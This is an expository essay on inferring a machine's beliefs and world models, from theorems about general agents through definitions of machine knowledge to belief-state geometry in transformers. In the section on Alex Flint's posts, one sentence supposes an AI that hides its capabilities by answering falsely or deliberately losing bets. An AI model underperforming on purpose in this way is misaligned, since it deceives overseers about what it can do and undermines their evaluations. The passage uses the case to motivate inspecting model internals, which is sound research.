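To infer a machine's beliefs from its choices, Brafman and Tennenholtz had to take its goal from the designer's purpose. If a machine accepts goals as instructions, the observer can instead set a series of goals and note the machine's first move for each. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if such a machine succeeds often enough at enough goals, its choices determine a world model, meaning the probabilities of what follows each action in each situation.

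The theorem bears on an old dispute in AI about whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without any internal representation. Engineers have since trained many capable agents without building a model into them. Richens and colleagues asked whether such agents could work without having any model at all.

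### The setting and the theorem

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability p. Each combination of s, a and s′ is called a transition and has its own p. The agent always observes which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other through some series of actions.

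A goal consists of conditions that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. Conditions can form a sequence, and sequences can be joined by "or". A goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of actions that must all work, or find an engineer and alert her. If the repair is difficult, the robot does better to look for the engineer, so its choice is evidence about its chances of success.

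The agent is a policy, a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth d, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. For example, if the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

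Theorem 1 states that for any d above 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound gets tighter as the agent fails less or handles deeper goals. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs goals about ten times as deep as an optimal agent's to give the same bound, but enough depth makes up for any failure rate below 1. In practice, the bound can still be too loose to be informative about rare transitions. If p is 0.01 and the depth is 101, the bound for an optimal agent is 0.014, which is more than p itself, so the agent needn't have learned that the transition can happen.

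Unlike Savage, Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent's preferences are coherent. They assume only that it succeeds.

### Finding the switch

Suppose a robot stands in front of a stiff door that swings shut by itself. When the robot pushes, the door opens with probability 0.7, but the observer doesn't know this probability. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can push now and then get the door open at most k times in ten tries, or wait now and then get it open more than k times in ten tries. The first action only commits the robot to one of these two options.

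The robot can't influence how often the door opens. It can always get back to the door for another try, so its best chance of success on each branch is simply the binomial probability of that many openings. An optimal robot picks the likelier branch:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Wait |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Wait |
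| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Push |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Push |

The observer raises k until the first action switches, which here happens at k = 7. With n = 10 tries, he can estimate the probability as k/n, or 0.7, and the error formula above is based on this estimate. For agents with a small failure rate, Richens and colleagues use (k − ½)/n, which gives 0.65. Ten tries can't give a more precise estimate, because an optimal robot would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.74. With a hundred tries it would switch at 70, and the two estimates would be 0.7 and 0.695.

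Each of these choices is a bet at even odds, like those in the previous section, except that the prize is success at a goal the observer has set. If the agent pursues the goal it is given, success counts the same however it comes about, so the ambiguity in the two delivery robots' bets disappears.

A less than optimal robot may choose the worse branch when the two chances of success are close. Pushing at k = 6 gives it a 0.35 chance instead of the 0.65 it would get by waiting, a shortfall of 46%. Waiting at k = 7 gives a shortfall of 38%. A robot with a failure rate below 0.38 must therefore switch at exactly 7, while one with a failure rate of 0.5 may switch at 6, 7 or 8.

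The error formula comes from the same reasoning. If the agent switches at k, the probability of at most k openings and the probability of at least k openings must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For an optimal agent this fraction is a half, so k is the median number of openings. For other agents the fraction is smaller, but Chebyshev's inequality still limits how far k can be from the average number of openings, np. Dividing this limit by n gives a limit on the error in p. Each try adds two conditions to the goal (be at the door and push, then get the right result), so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. The bound for an optimal robot is then √(0.42/20), or about 0.145.

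To recover the whole world model, the observer repeats the procedure for every transition.

### Experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten agents for each amount of training. They also used simpler goals, in which one branch requires a transition to happen several times in a row and the other requires it to fail several times in a row. The average error in the recovered probabilities was:

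| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and Theorem 1 gave no useful guarantee. The procedure still worked because the agents' average failure rate was low.

However, all these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training and planned with those estimates. The procedure had no access to the estimates, but they existed for it to recover, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent trained without a model acquires one. The agents with 500 training steps had tried each action in each state only about five times on average. Deeper goals barely reduce the error for these agents, presumably because the procedure has already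 recovered most of what they expect and their expectations are wrong.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. To find out whether this was a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues considered agents that optimize only for the next state. They proved that nobody can extract even a rough estimate of any transition probability from such an agent, including an optimal one.

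Suppose a robot wants a gate to be open at the next step and presses the left of two buttons. This choice is optimal whether both buttons work 1% of the time or 99% of the time. At most, it shows that the left button is no worse than the right. An agent needs more than comparisons between actions if it has to weigh one number of openings against another.

### Changing the environment instead of the goal

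This line of work began with a theorem by two of the same researchers, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They kept the agent's objective fixed and changed its environment, for example by forcing one variable to take a certain value. They looked for the mixtures of such changes at which the agent's best decision switches. They proved that, for almost all environments, the policy of an agent that decides optimally after every such change determines a causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying images, and not tasks such as a robot pushing a door.

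A causal model contains more than transition probabilities do. In an environment with a barometer, for example, a world model of the 2025 kind gives the probability of each combination of needle position and air pressure at the next step, but it generally doesn't determine which causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in this environment without knowing the causal direction. But if somebody glues the needle in place, an agent that doesn't know it will misjudge the pressure. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

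### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents choose partly at random, and few observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. With an agent that randomises, the observer looks for the k at which pushing becomes more likely than waiting. The failure rate has to be below a half, because an agent that chooses its branch by tossing a fair coin always has at least half the best chance of success, yet the observer learns nothing from its choices.

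Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The goal "at most 6 openings in 10 tries" is 848 sequences of openings and failures joined by "or". He showed that for agents that don't randomise, goals with only two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to log n/n.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average over the test goals, whereas Theorem 1 requires it to do well on each one. His proof depends on how much a wrong choice lowers performance. If the likelier branch has probability ½ + m and the agent picks the other branch with probability w, its shortfall is w × 4m/(1 + 2m). An agent that always chooses wrongly has a shortfall of 46% when m is 0.15, as with the door at k = 6, but less than 4% when m is 0.01. Good performance therefore constrains the agent's choices only when one branch is clearly likelier. To recover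 p, the observer adds up the agent's probabilities of waiting at each k from 0 to n, subtracts ½ and divides by n. An optimal robot waits at the seven values from 0 to 6, which gives 0.65 again.

Cifuentes proved that the observer can recover the transition probabilities when states are hidden, even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot that can't tell an open door from a closed one can still pursue the goals because they have no deadline. If it moves at random, it will sooner or later have pushed the door ten times, and being able to see the door wouldn't improve its chances. It only has to get the first action right, and the right first action depends on p. Because success is defined by the true states, the robot can achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold if there is a penalty for taking too long. It also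 might not hold if the goals are stated in terms of observations, because when every state produces the same observation, the best policy doesn't depend on p and nobody can recover p from it.

Nayebi states his tests for hidden states in terms of observations. The agent bets on whether a given series of actions will produce one of a given set of observation sequences. The observer can't recover the transition probabilities this way, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. But Nayebi shows that an agent that bets well needs a memory that distinguishes histories after which the odds clearly differ. Suppose the door looks the same whether or not it is locked, but the robot heard the lock click on one occasion and not on another. To bet well both times, the robot must retain some trace of the click. These bets are closer to expectations in the ordinary sense, since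 they concern what the agent will observe.

### Guarantees for single transitions

Requiring one failure rate to hold for all goals is a strong assumption. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose next action depends only on the current state and the goal. They proved that, for any failure rate below 1, every suboptimal agent of this kind exceeds that rate on some goal, possibly a very deep one. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent with 99% of the best chance of achieving a subgoal once has about 37% of the best chance of achieving it a hundred times in a row. This result is consistent with Theorem 1, which fixes a maximum depth, but it makes the theorem's assumption hardest to satisfy at the depths where the bound is most informative.

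Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They offer the agent a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 occurrences in n tries, and raise r until the agent prefers r. An optimal robot at the door first prefers r when r = 7, which gives an estimate of (r + ½)/(n + 1), or 0.68. The observer accepts the estimate only if the true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, and so must already know that probability, perhaps from a simulator or logged data. The procedure can show where an agent's model is accurate, but not what the agent expects elsewhere.

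In a test with 20 states and a horizon of 100, Lu and colleagues' bound on the error was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the formula in Theorem 1. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Richens and colleagues also derived a tighter bound for agents with small failure rates. In a second test, which used a maze with 625 states, the agent fetched a key and unlocked a door by a nearly optimal route when Lu and colleagues placed them at certified transitions. The agent often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification.

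### Are these the agent's own expectations?

Theorem 1 shows that someone who knows the robot's policy can work out how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world model. They don't claim that the agent plans with this model or that the robot expects the door to open seven times in ten, and they decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

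Part of the difficulty is that an observer can infer a probability that the agent does not represent. An engineer who knows the door well could write out a huge table of the right action for every history and every goal up to depth 21. A robot that merely looks up its next action in this table satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 1, so the observer can recover the probability from its choices, although the table contains only actions. This is enough to ascribe a belief to the robot on a dispositional account, but not on a representational one.

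A more serious objection, which applies even to behavioural definitions, is that a definition of belief has to allow for false beliefs. The theorem measures success in the actual environment, so its guarantee is useful only when the agent's expectations are roughly right. Suppose the robot acts as if the door opens with probability 0.4. It will switch at k = 4, where the branch it chooses actually succeeds with probability 0.05 and the other with probability 0.95. Its failure rate is about 0.95, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about it, even though its choices make its false expectation plain.

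The best reply is a variant that Richens and colleagues describe, in which the observer assumes that the agent does well by its own world model, to within δ, rather than in the actual environment. The same proof works, and the procedure recovers the agent's model whether or not it is accurate. For the robot that switches at 4, the observer would report an expectation of about 0.4. This requires much less than Savage's theorem, because the observer needs only the action that the agent picks, and the agent's choices can be somewhat worse than optimal by its own model.

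The variant answers the objection about false expectations, but it assumes that the agent has a world model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove. Behaviour alone may not justify that assumption. Lu and colleagues show that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as doing well. They add that poor performance may come from bad planning rather than a wrong model. A robot that had the right probability but miscalculated the odds could also switch at 4, so the observer again has to separate the robot's beliefs from its decision rule.

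He can at least check whether the recovered numbers are consistent. The estimates from ten tries and from a hundred should roughly agree, and the estimates for all the possible results of one action should add up to about 1. An agent that always takes the "at most k" branch fails this check, because with enough tries the procedure gives it a probability near zero for every result. Since an agent could easily fail, passing is informative about how it behaves across many goals, though it wouldn't show that the agent calculates with probabilities.

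### What the experimenter supplies

Richens and colleagues call their procedure unsupervised because its only input is the policy. But to run it, an experimenter has to choose a state, an action and a result, and write them into a goal. In the door example, the experimenter decided that the alternatives are "open" and "not open", that pushing is one action, and that the robot should aim for a certain number of openings. The recovered expectation is therefore always a credence in an alternative the experimenter chose.

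Suppose the robot distinguishes a door that is ajar from one that is wide open, and expects the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.2. An experimenter who asks only about "open" will recover 0.7 and won't learn that the robot makes the distinction. He could recover both numbers by listing the two states separately, but nothing in the procedure would show him that he needs to. Nayebi describes the limit from the agent's side, arguing that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that the goals never test.

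The agent must also be able to accept goals written in the experimenter's terms. McCarthy's thermostat accepts only a temperature setting, so nobody can ask it to choose between the goals "at most six warm mornings in ten" and "more than six warm mornings in ten".

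## Reading belief from a machine's internal states

An observer can't give a thermostat a goal about warm mornings, but can take off its cover and see which way the metal strip has bent. McCarthy's table matched the strip's position to a belief, but he wrote it by hand for one device. A structural definition that covers many machines needs a general rule for determining what an internal state is a belief about.

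### Knowledge as correlation

In 1985 the usual view in AI was that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or sentences from which it can derive the fact. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, called this view "very limited". He proposed to analyse knowledge as a relation between a machine's state and the state of its environment, an approach known as situated automata. On this approach, a machine knows that p if p is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in its present state. A thermostat therefore knows that the room is too cold if its strip is bent to a position it reaches only when the room is too cold.

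The machine needs no stored sentences for this. An online survey page, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994), describes a program called RULER that builds such machines. The programmer tells RULER what the inputs mean ("whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining"), which facts always hold ("whenever it is raining, the ground is wet") and how the world changes (wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out). The programmer also specifies what an output should mean, for example that the ground is wet if a certain bit is on. RULER then produces a circuit whose output has that meaning, although the circuit contains no symbol for rain or the ground.

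Suppose a garden controller has two sensors, and its internal state is simply the pair of readings. The rain sensor responds to heavy rain but misses drizzle, and the ground sensor responds whenever the ground is wet. Its designer lists four possible situations:

| Situation | Rain sensor | Ground sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, wet ground | On | On |
| Drizzle, wet ground | Off | On |
| No rain, ground still wet | Off | On |
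| No rain, dry ground | Off | Off |

When both sensors are on, the controller knows that it is raining heavily. When only the ground sensor is on, it knows that the ground is wet but not whether it is drizzling, because two situations put it in that state. When both are off, it knows that there isn't even drizzle. Its rain sensor can't detect drizzle, but the ground is wet in every rainy situation on the list. Even without the ground sensor, the controller would know that the ground is wet whenever the rain sensor is on. The designer inferred wet ground from rain when he drew up the list, and no part of the controller makes that inference.

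### Runs and points

Computer scientists who study networks arrived at the same definition. Engineers often explain a communication protocol by saying that once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) made such statements precise. Halpern and Moses later developed the theory in a textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge*, with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi.

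A run is a complete description of one execution of the system, from beginning to end, and a point is a run together with a time. At each point, every processor has a view, which depends only on its own history: its initial state, the messages it has sent and received, and its clock readings if it has a clock. Halpern and Moses identify the whole system with the set R of its possible runs. Processor i then knows p at a point (r, t) exactly when

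p is true at every point (r′, t′) of R at which i has the same view as at (r, t).

The choice of R can change what a processor knows even when its circuits and memory contents stay the same. Suppose a sender with a clock sent a packet two seconds ago and has received nothing back. If messages can get lost, R contains one run in which the packet was lost and another in which it arrived but the acknowledgement was lost. The sender has the same view in both, so it doesn't know whether the packet arrived. If instead every message in R arrives within a second, the sender knows that the packet arrived.

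The observer also chooses the view. The finest view is the processor's complete history, which gives the processor at least as much knowledge of the basic facts as any other view. If a processor has the same view at every point, it knows only what is true throughout R. Halpern and Moses don't think any one interpretation of knowledge is the correct one. They suggest that for some applications it may be better to say a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears in its database.

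Where the observer draws the machine's boundary also matters. Suppose the garden controller's two sensors feed separate processors, and only the ground sensor is on. The rain processor knows that it isn't raining heavily, and the ground processor knows that the ground is wet. Neither knows both facts, but someone who combined their views would. Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge.

The definition can be useful, which is what McCarthy wanted from talk of belief. Suppose two generals must attack together or not at all, and can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. When the first message arrives, general B knows that A wants to attack, but A doesn't know that B knows. When B's reply arrives, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that the reply arrived. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other general knows. A guaranteed joint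 attack would require common knowledge of the plan, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Halpern and Moses proved that the generals can't attain common knowledge when messages may be lost, so no protocol can guarantee the attack.

### What this definition costs

Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, pointed out that knowledge defined by correlation can satisfy the logic S5 even if the machine stores no formulas. In S5, whatever a machine knows is true. If it knows p, and knows that p implies q, it knows q. For any p, it knows whether it knows p. It also knows everything that is true in all possible situations.

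With these properties, a garden controller knows every theorem of arithmetic, since the theorems are true in all situations. A processor that stores the product of two huge prime numbers knows the two primes, even if no computer could find them in the lifetime of the universe. Halpern and Moses accept that a processor may have knowledge without being "aware" of it and without doing any computation to obtain it. This is harmless in a proof about what a protocol can achieve, but it would lead us to expect far too much of a machine when predicting what it will do next.

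The definition also doesn't allow the machine to have false beliefs. Suppose a child empties a watering can over the controller on a sunny day, so that both sensors come on. An observer who uses the designer's list will conclude that the controller knows it is raining heavily, although it isn't raining. He can repair the list by adding a fifth situation, "no rain, child with watering can". But then two situations put the controller in this state, so it no longer knows that it is raining when both sensors are on, even in a downpour. A single possible malfunction has this effect, however rare it is. Neither list allows the natural description, that the controller mistakenly believes it is raining.

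Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a machine's beliefs as a set of worlds, and these beliefs can be mistaken. An observer has to infer the set from the machine's actions, because the machine's internal state alone doesn't determine the set.

### Measuring the correlation

Instead of requiring a correlation without exceptions, an observer can measure how strong it is. The usual measure is mutual information. It uses entropy, which is, roughly, the average number of yes-or-no questions that someone needs to identify the value of an uncertain quantity. The mutual information between a machine's state M and its environment E is

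I(M; E) = H(M) + H(E) − H(M, E),

where H(M) and H(E) are their separate entropies and H(M, E) is the entropy of the pair. If the two are independent, it is zero. Otherwise it is the number of questions about the environment that someone saves, on average, by looking at the machine.

Suppose the four situations on the garden controller's list are equally likely. Someone who can't see the controller needs two yes-or-no questions to identify the situation. Someone who can see it needs none if the sensors agree and one if only the ground sensor is on, which happens half the time. Seeing the controller saves 1.5 questions on average, so the mutual information is 1.5 bits.

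This measure tolerates error. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a sensor gives the wrong reading one day in ten. The sensor never knows whether it is raining in Rosenschein's sense, but it has about 0.53 bits of mutual information with the rain. A sensor that is always right has one full bit, and so does a sensor that is always wrong, because someone who knows how it works can learn the weather from either. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a true belief from a false one, since it measures how much a state reveals without assigning the state a content.

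Mutual information also depends on the probabilities the observer assigns. Suppose a machine reverses each day's rain reading if a coin lands heads, then stores the result. The stored reading has no mutual information with the rain for an observer who doesn't know how the coin landed, but one bit for an observer who does.

### Flint's search for a physical definition

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, tried in a series of posts to define knowledge as a physical property that an observer could detect in any region of any system. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it means, in terms of physics, to claim that knowledge is accumulating in a region of a closed physical system. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, a reader suggested finding out what an AI knows from its answers and bets. Flint (2021) replied that an AI that wanted to appear less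 capable than it is might answer falsely or deliberately lose money on bets. He therefore wanted a definition that he could apply to the AI's internals.

He considered four definitions. The simplest is resemblance, where a region gains knowledge as it comes to look more like its surroundings. A chart of a coastline fits this definition, but a computer can store the same chart as zeros and ones, which look nothing like a coast.

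Mutual information covers both charts, since it doesn't matter how a state represents the coast as long as the two vary together. But it also covers almost everything else. If a computer uses a camera to find an object in a shipping container, light from the object also strikes the computer's case and alters it microscopically. Over many trials, the case will have high mutual information with the object's position. Similarly, a rock that absorbs light reflected from the Earth accumulates information about human affairs.

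The commenter duck_master accepted this consequence. He held that the rock considered as a quantum object does know about human affairs, while the rock considered as an ordinary large object, without its microscopic detail, knows little more than its rough composition and largest cracks. Flint replied that he needed a definition that identifies what an AI can act on. He might switch off his robot vacuum cleaner if it had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, but he would be less concerned if it had only recorded videos of people, even if the videos contained the data needed to build that understanding. In reply, duck_master limited the term "actionable knowledge" to representations simple enough for an agent to use without much difficulty. A computer that records only a cryptographically scrambled version of everything it observes would then have knowledge but no actionable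 knowledge.

Flint's third definition excludes the rock by counting only differences between groups of physical states. In a computer's memory, many arrangements of electrons count as a 1 and many others as a 0. Anyone who knows all the ones and zeros can predict the next ones and zeros without knowing where the electrons are. Flint calls such a grouping a digital abstraction layer, and proposed measuring the mutual information between the ones and zeros in a region and the detailed physical state of the whole system. But by this measure, a video camera that records constantly would accumulate more knowledge than a person who watches the same scene and understands it. Turning recordings into a useful model adds no observations, so it can't increase the mutual information and usually reduces it.

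The whole system must include the machine itself if the machine is to know things about itself, and this creates a further difficulty. A commenter on *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* pointed out that the ones and zeros are a function of the electrons' positions. Their mutual information with the whole system therefore equals their own entropy, whether they encode a circuit diagram of the machine or gibberish. Flint had thought that abstraction layers solved the problem of self-knowledge, but conceded that they don't.

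### Knowledge as commitment

The fourth definition involves action. In Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), a computer searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to transmit to it only once. Before the search, its chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. As it homes in on a position, it becomes likely to succeed if the satellite is there and to fail if the satellite is anywhere else. Gaining knowledge makes its performance depend more on how the world is.

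Flint turned this into a test that he called kidnapping. A go-kart with a camera approaches a right turn and begins to plan for it. The experimenter freezes the world, swaps in a left turn and lets the kart continue. The kart takes the left turn worse than if it had approached that turn from the start, and the size of the loss measures how much it had learned about the right turn. A simpler kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself loses nothing, since it had no plan. A kart that drives the same way while recording everything on a hard drive also loses nothing, so recording data does not count as learning under this test. The test also allows for error, because the kidnapped kart acts as though the road still bends to the right.

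The counterexample is a ship that draws an accurate map of a coastline and then sinks. Nobody ever acts on the map, so the test detects no knowledge, but anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen an accurate map. Flint insisted on this case because he would want to find out about a vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology before the vacuum cleaner used it.

One reader objected that either both the sunken map and the kart's hard drive seem to contain knowledge or neither does, since someone could retrieve either and learn from it, though the drive would take more computation to use. The reader suggested separating how much knowledge a region contains from how easily a given agent can extract it. Another proposal defines knowledge relative to an agent. Under this definition, a parchment contains knowledge of the coastline for a navigator to the extent that he can make his steering depend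 on the coastline by looking only at the parchment. Ten thousand hours of film taken from ships would contain the same knowledge in a less accessible form, because he would have to work through the film before he could steer by it.

This is probably the best of the replies, since it explains both why the map counts and why the film counts for less. But it gives up the aim of a definition in purely physical terms. Someone has to specify what the navigator can do and what he wants, and the reader who proposed it saw that a navigator with no reason to visit that coast would be a problem for the definition. The kidnapping test similarly requires a standard of good driving, since the experimenter can't measure a loss in performance without one. Another commenter, Chris Leong, doubted that knowledge independent of any goal would have a nice definition.

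### States that update like credences

Mutual information also does not capture how a machine's state changes when new evidence arrives. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, based their test on that change. They define a machine as a set of internal states, a set of inputs and a possibly random rule that gives the next state from the current state and an input. An interpretation of the machine assigns each internal state credences about a hidden variable in the outside world. It also includes a model that gives the probabilities with which the hidden variable changes and produces inputs.

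The interpretation is consistent if the credences change as Bayes' rule requires. More exactly, whenever the input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, the following must hold for every possible value h′ of the hidden variable at the next step:

ψ(h′ and s | y) = ψ(s | y) × ψ(h′ | y′).

Here ψ(… | y) is the credence that the interpretation assigns to the machine in state y. The left-hand side is the machine's credence, before the input, that the input will be s and the hidden variable will then be h′. The right-hand side multiplies its credence in s by its credence in h′ after it has received s.

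Suppose a monitor outside a pump room listens once an hour. The pump is either busy or idle, and from one hour to the next it stays as it was with probability 0.9. The monitor hears a hum with probability 0.8 if the pump is busy and 0.3 if it is idle. It starts in a state to which the observer assigns a credence of 0.5 that the pump is busy, and then it hears a hum. By Bayes' rule, its credence that the pump is busy should become

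(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

The pump may change before the next hour, so the credence that it will be busy then is

0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68.

The observer's interpretation is consistent only if it assigns 0.68 to the state that the monitor has now entered. The same calculation gives the credences for longer histories:

| Sounds heard, in order | Credence that the pump will be busy next hour | Credence in a hum next hour |
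|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hum | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Hum, hum | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Hum, silence | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Silence, hum | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Silence, silence | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The order matters because the pump may have changed since the earlier sound. The last column contains expectations in the strict sense because it concerns what the monitor will observe.

A simpler monitor that stores only the last sound fails the test for this model. A hum puts it in the same state whichever state it was in before. Under the model, different credences before a hum always lead to different credences after it, so the monitor's two states would have to have the same credence. That credence would then have to stay the same after either sound, which is impossible under the model. For example, a credence of about 0.85 stays the same after a hum but falls to 0.59 after a silence. The monitor's state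 still has mutual information with the pump's, which is enough for Flint's second definition, so this test is stricter than that definition.

The consistency test is also more lenient than Rosenschein's definition because it allows false beliefs. Consistency depends only on the machine's internal workings, not on what produces its inputs. If someone moves a monitor that passes the test to a room where the only hum comes from a refrigerator, the monitor's states still update correctly under the pump model, so it has consistent but false beliefs about a busy pump. Virgo and colleagues add that a machine's model may have a different causal structure from the world. For example, an interpretation may treat inputs as independent samples when each one influences the next.

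The test doesn't constrain how a machine reacts to an input it is certain it won't receive. Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the machine may adopt any credences. Brafman and Tennenholtz allowed the same freedom when new information rules out everything a machine believed.

For a machine with finitely many states, the test depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Suppose that, whatever the input, the monitor's memory has a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any of its states. Every state can then follow every other, so an interpretation must assign them all the same credences. This leaves only trivial interpretations, in which the machine never learns anything. Since real hardware is never perfectly reliable, a definition for actual devices would have to accept approximate updating. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist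 for approximate inference but leave them to future work.

### One machine, several interpretations

Passing the test doesn't determine what a machine believes. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that keeps separate counts of two inputs, which we can call heads and tails. Both counts start at 1. On one interpretation, the machine is estimating the bias of a coin, which could be anything from 0 to 1. When the counts are i for heads and j for tails, its credence in heads on the next flip is i/(i + j).

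They also describe a machine that stores only k, the number of heads minus the number of tails. On their interpretation, this machine is certain that the coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, but uncertain which. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds are 3ᵏ to 1. But the two counts determine k, so the machine that stores both can also be interpreted this way.

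The two interpretations can imply different expectations for the counting machine. After six heads and four tails, its counts are 7 and 5. If it is estimating an unknown bias, its credence in heads on the next flip is 7/12, or about 0.58. If it is choosing between two biases, k is 2 and the odds are 9 to 1, so its credence in heads is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. After sixty heads and forty tails, the two credences are 0.60 and 0.75. Both interpretations are consistent after every possible series of flips, and further study of how the counts change will give no reason to prefer one over the other.

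Some interpretations fail, as the pump model did for the cheap monitor, so we can't read just any belief into any object. But an observer with several consistent interpretations needs something besides consistency to choose between them. Virgo and colleagues mention the designer's intention, or what evolution selected for. If the machine also acted, its behaviour could decide. Suppose we know its goals and decision rule, and it takes bets on heads only when its credence is above 0.65. After six heads and four tails, it will take the bet under the second interpretation and refuse it under the first.

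An observer could also prefer the model that best fits the machine's actual environment. Virgo and colleagues suggest that this may be an important idea behind the free energy principle, which holds that a physical system's internal states encode probabilities about the world outside it. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the observer would prefer the interpretation in which the coin's bias is unknown. To apply this rule, the observer must know what produces the machine's inputs.

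### Belief states in transformers

Researchers do know when they build the source of the inputs themselves. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from artificial sources. Like the pump, each source moved at random among a few hidden states, and the probability of each symbol depended on the hidden state. The networks received only the symbols.

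For every history of symbols, the researchers calculated the credences that an ideal observer would have in the hidden states, as in the table above. These credences are a point on a line if there are two hidden states and a point in a triangle if there are three. For one of the three-state sources, the points for all possible histories form a fractal. The researchers then looked for a linear map from the network's activations to these points, which would calculate each credence as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The activations came from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

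With some sources, two histories give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. Shai and colleagues found that a network trained on such a source distinguished these histories, so it had retained information about later symbols that it didn't need to predict the next one. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activations from several layers.

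The linear map partly addresses Flint's worry about information that is present but unusable, since a weighted sum is about the simplest way to extract a number from a network. But the researchers fitted the weights using credences they had calculated themselves. A good fit shows only that the credences are available in the activations. To show that the network uses them, someone would have to alter the activations and see whether the predictions change accordingly.

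Later work examined how the networks arrive at these states. The pump monitor updates one credence hour by hour, whereas a transformer processes all the symbols so far in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, performs only a partial version of Bayesian updating. In deeper networks, later layers refine the result. An observer who looked only at the early layers would find a predictably distorted version of the ideal credences.

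When a source has several parts, the number of joint hidden states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Factored Representations*, found that networks keep separate credences about each part when the parts are independent given the symbols. Early in training, networks tend to do this even when the parts are not independent, which makes them somewhat less accurate. They then resemble an agent that has credences about two questions but ignores the connection between the answers.

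A more fundamental limit is that a network's activations can summarise the sequence so far and determine what to expect next without being credences over a finite list of alternatives of which exactly one is true. In *Neural Networks Leverage Nominally Quantum and Post-Quantum Representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai trained networks on sequences that no source with finitely many ordinary hidden states can generate, but that have compact descriptions in the mathematics of quantum theory or a generalisation of it. The networks' activations matched those descriptions.

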